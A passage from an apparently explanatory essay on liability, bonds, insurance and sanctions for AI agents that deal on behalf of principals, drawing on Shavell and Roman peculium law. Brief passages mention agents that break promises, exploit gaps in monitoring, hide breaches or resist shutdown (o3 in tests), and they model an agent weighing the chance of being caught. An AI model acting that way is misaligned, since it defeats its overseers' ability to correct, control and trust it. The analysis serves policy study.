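If no check would work, Arbel and colleagues argue that making the human pay "supplies no deterrence" and may seem unfair. But Shavell's analysis suggests that liability also influences whether people take up an activity at all. Suppose each deal earns the entrepreneur 3 and the agent still breaks one promise in ten. An entrepreneur who is liable for the full harm expects to pay 10 per deal in damages and stops using the agent, whereas one with only 10 at stake expects to pay 1 and carries on. So full liability can prevent harm even when the entrepreneur can't control the agent, but any useful work the agent did is lost too.

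Hadfield and Koh note that courts might not impose this liability for harm that nobody could foresee. Since 1 January 2026, California's law AB 316 has barred an AI system's developers and users, and anyone who altered it, from defending themselves by blaming the AI, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

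If the principal is poor, the injured party may try to sue the agent's creator or vendor. A US court has allowed discrimination claims against the software company Workday to proceed on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. PYMNTS reports a law firm's warning that an agreement between vendors and their business customers about who bears a loss doesn't bind consumers or regulators.

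Greater liability also gives principals a reason to keep their wealth out of claimants' reach. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, cites research suggesting that parties who are liable for someone else's conduct may reduce their capital to limit what they can lose. The entrepreneur could divide the business among ten companies with 1 in each.

### A fund the master owned

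Roman law had a precedent for the set-aside budget. An enslaved person could own nothing, but a master could entrust them with a fund, called a *peculium*, to manage and trade with while the master still owned it. *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, by Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, discusses businesses run this way between the second century BC and the second century AD, including some in which several masters jointly owned the manager. It describes the arrangement as an indirect way to achieve limited liability.

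A supplier who dealt with the enslaved manager could sue the master. The master owed any proceeds used for the master's own benefit and, beyond that, only as much as the peculium contained. If the master put 10 into the peculium and the manager ran up a debt of 100 without enriching the master, the supplier could collect 10. The limit protected the master's other wealth, but the supplier still faced the judgment-proof problem and had no way to collect the other 90.

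In *Callistus's Case*, Zwalve describes how Callistus made a contract with a slave and then wanted to sue the owner. The owner claimed to owe no more than the peculium, the fund the slave was allowed to manage. In about AD 222, Callistus asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether there were grounds for collecting the rest. Under Roman law, a master could be liable for the whole debt if he had authorised the particular deal or had appointed the slave to manage the business it belonged to. Likewise, an AI agent's principal might be liable only up to a limited budget for routine purchases, but liable in full for a larger purchase the principal had approved.

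The peculium also saved masters the work of supervision. The jurist Papinian explained that a master could gain possession of goods a slave acquired through the fund, even without knowing about them, because otherwise masters would have had to keep checking what was in it. People who give an agent a budget instead of approving each purchase save themselves the same trouble.

The Roman fund had a serious weakness as security, though. *Incomplete Organizations*, by the legal scholar Hansmann and co-authors, finds that the fund didn't give the business's creditors first claim on the business's assets. The master's personal creditors could compete for the money, so a supplier had to worry about the master's private debts as well as the business. The master could also deduct whatever the slave owed the master before a supplier collected anything. A budget that an AI agent's principal keeps in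 an ordinary bank account has much the same weakness, since the principal can withdraw the money and the principal's other creditors can pursue it. Putting the money in a company largely solves this, because the owner's personal creditors can take the owner's shares but generally not the company's cash.

In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo discussed a "digital peculium", a fund that would keep people from being ruined by their robots' decisions and still give the robots' trading partners something to collect. Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation with a similar purpose, but its fund would belong to a separate legal entity. They expect people to want to keep an agent's money separate from their own, because few would trust an agent with access to all their accounts. They also expect some of these corporations to hold more money than others, and trading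 partners to turn down large deals with those that hold too little.

The Roman peculium could motivate the enslaved person who managed it, since masters sometimes let enslaved people buy their freedom with their savings. An AI agent that wants nothing for itself has no such motive, so a set-aside budget mainly influences its principal. An entrepreneur who sets aside a fund of 10 can lose only 10, whoever manages it.

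### Deposits and who can afford them

A bond is the data company's own money, which it loses if it breaks the promise. Escrow, by contrast, usually holds the buyer's payment. If the retailer has a 50% chance of proving a breach, a bond of 45 gives the company an expected loss of 22.5 from breaking the promise, more than the 20 it would gain. At 5% interest, tying up 45 for a month costs about 0.19. This is a cheap way to prevent a loss of 100, provided someone trustworthy decides when the company forfeits the bond.

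The data company, however, has only 10. In a 2005 paper, Shavell examines a related policy, a law that lets people engage in a risky activity only if they own some minimum amount. This keeps out people who would take little care because they have little to lose, but also some whose work is worth more than the harm it causes on average. With the entrepreneur's review, the data company has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 100, for an average harm of 2. A deal that gains 6 before subtracting that harm and the cost of the review is worthwhile, but a rule requiring assets of 100 would prevent it. Shavell concludes that the best minimum is below the full harm.

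Shavell also argues that such requirements tend to do more harm than good when the possible victims are the firm's customers. If the retailer can see that the data company holds only 10, it can offer a lower price, ask for a bond or buy elsewhere. A legal minimum is easier to justify when customers can't see the balance, or when the agent could harm people who never agreed to deal with it.

### What insurance does to care

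The data company can't post a bond of 45, but it may be able to pay an insurance premium of 3. It probably won't buy the insurance unless the retailer insists or the law requires it, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000 spends seven-tenths of the premium on such losses. For the data company, the share would be nine-tenths.

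Whether insurance makes the company more careful depends on whether the insurer can check its precautions. Suppose a policy covers the full 100 and, leaving aside the insurer's expenses, costs 5 without the entrepreneur's review and 2 with it. If the insurer can confirm that the review takes place, the entrepreneur spends 1 on it and saves 3 on the premium. If the insurer can't confirm it, it charges 5 either way and pays for every failure, so the entrepreneur has no reason to do the review. Insurance can then make the company less careful. An uninsured company with 40 at stake would pay for the review because it cuts the expected loss by 1.2, but the same company with full cover would skip it.

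AI agents may be easier for an insurer to monitor than human employees, because software can record every message and payment. In October 2026, a San Francisco startup called Harbor raised $10 million for a business built on this advantage. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. In Shavell's terms, it would be an insurer that can observe care. But it would observe only the agents' actions, and an agent might behave well until it found a gap in the monitoring.

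Other insurers have begun to write policies for agents. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a separate AI liability policy for small and medium-sized US businesses. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that it covers both the business's own losses and claims by others. It applies when, for example, an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data, gives inaccurate answers or is manipulated by an outsider. Cowbell sells the policy on a non-admitted basis, which generally means that state regulators haven't approved its rates and that a state guarantee fund won't pay claims if the insurer fails. A retailer that relies on the policy should therefore check the insurer's finances too.

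Demand for these policies comes partly from gaps in older ones. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports that more general liability policies now include standard exclusions for AI. Cyber insurers have been working out whether an autonomous AI system fits their definition of an attacker, and who is liable when its actions cause a loss, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). A business may therefore discover only after a loss that its existing policy doesn't cover its agents.

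The new policies work better when an agent fails its principal than when it breaks a promise for its principal's benefit. If the data company's agent resold the computing time because the entrepreneur told it to, the retailer would be safer with a bond, because insurers usually refuse to cover harm that a policyholder causes on purpose.

Insurers also face the risk that copies of one model will fail together because they share a flaw. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 2% chance of a claim for 100, expects to pay 2,000, but it could owe 100,000 at once if all the agents run on the same flawed model. Premiums for agents may therefore need to be well above the average loss, and policies may need low limits.

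### Taking away a budget, access or computing power

An agent with no assets can still lose licences or permissions it needs. Arbel and colleagues count these as resources, along with money and computing power. The threat of losing any of these resources could deter an agent that recognises how much harder its goal would be to reach without it.

Suppose the data company's agent gains 2 points toward its goal from each deal and would gain 20 at once from a breach. The retailer catches half of all breaches and can have the agent's budget withdrawn, which would end its remaining deals. With 30 deals left, the agent risks losing 60 points by breaching. Its expected loss is 30, more than the 20 it would gain, so it keeps its promise. With 10 deals left, its expected loss is only 10, and the threat no longer deters it.

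An agent that is loyal to the entrepreneur may not care about losing its budget if the entrepreneur can start another copy with a new budget, since the new copy will do the work. The penalty matters to a loyal agent only if it also sets the entrepreneur back, for example because the ban covers every agent the entrepreneur uses.

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows how losing access to a platform can affect a company. Perplexity's shopping agent had been logging in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request to browse and buy. In March 2026, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against this, finding that the customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. By June the case was before a federal appeals court. The injunction restricted Perplexity's business regardless of the agent's goals, and no one had to collect damages. But a platform with this power can also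 use it to keep out competitors, which a law firm cited by PYMNTS sees as a risk to consumer choice.

Withdrawing access can be useful even when it deters nobody, because an agent without a payment card can't make another bad purchase. Shutdown is harder to use as a threat. An agent that doesn't care about continuing to run will ignore it, while one that cares a great deal may hide its breaches or resist the shutdown, as OpenAI's o3 did in tests. A smaller penalty, such as a lower spending limit for a month, leaves the agent with something to gain from behaving well.

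Language models breached less often under ContractSim's compliance prompts, which is some evidence that they respond to consequences even when they own nothing, but they may have taken the prompts as a hint about how to behave. A better test would vary the size of the penalty and the chance of being caught, to see whether breaches stop at roughly the point where the expected penalty exceeds the gain.

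None of these sanctions compensates the retailer. If the agent loses its budget, the money goes back to the entrepreneur unless a court or a contract directs it to the retailer. The retailer still needs someone who has 100 to pay for the missed launch.
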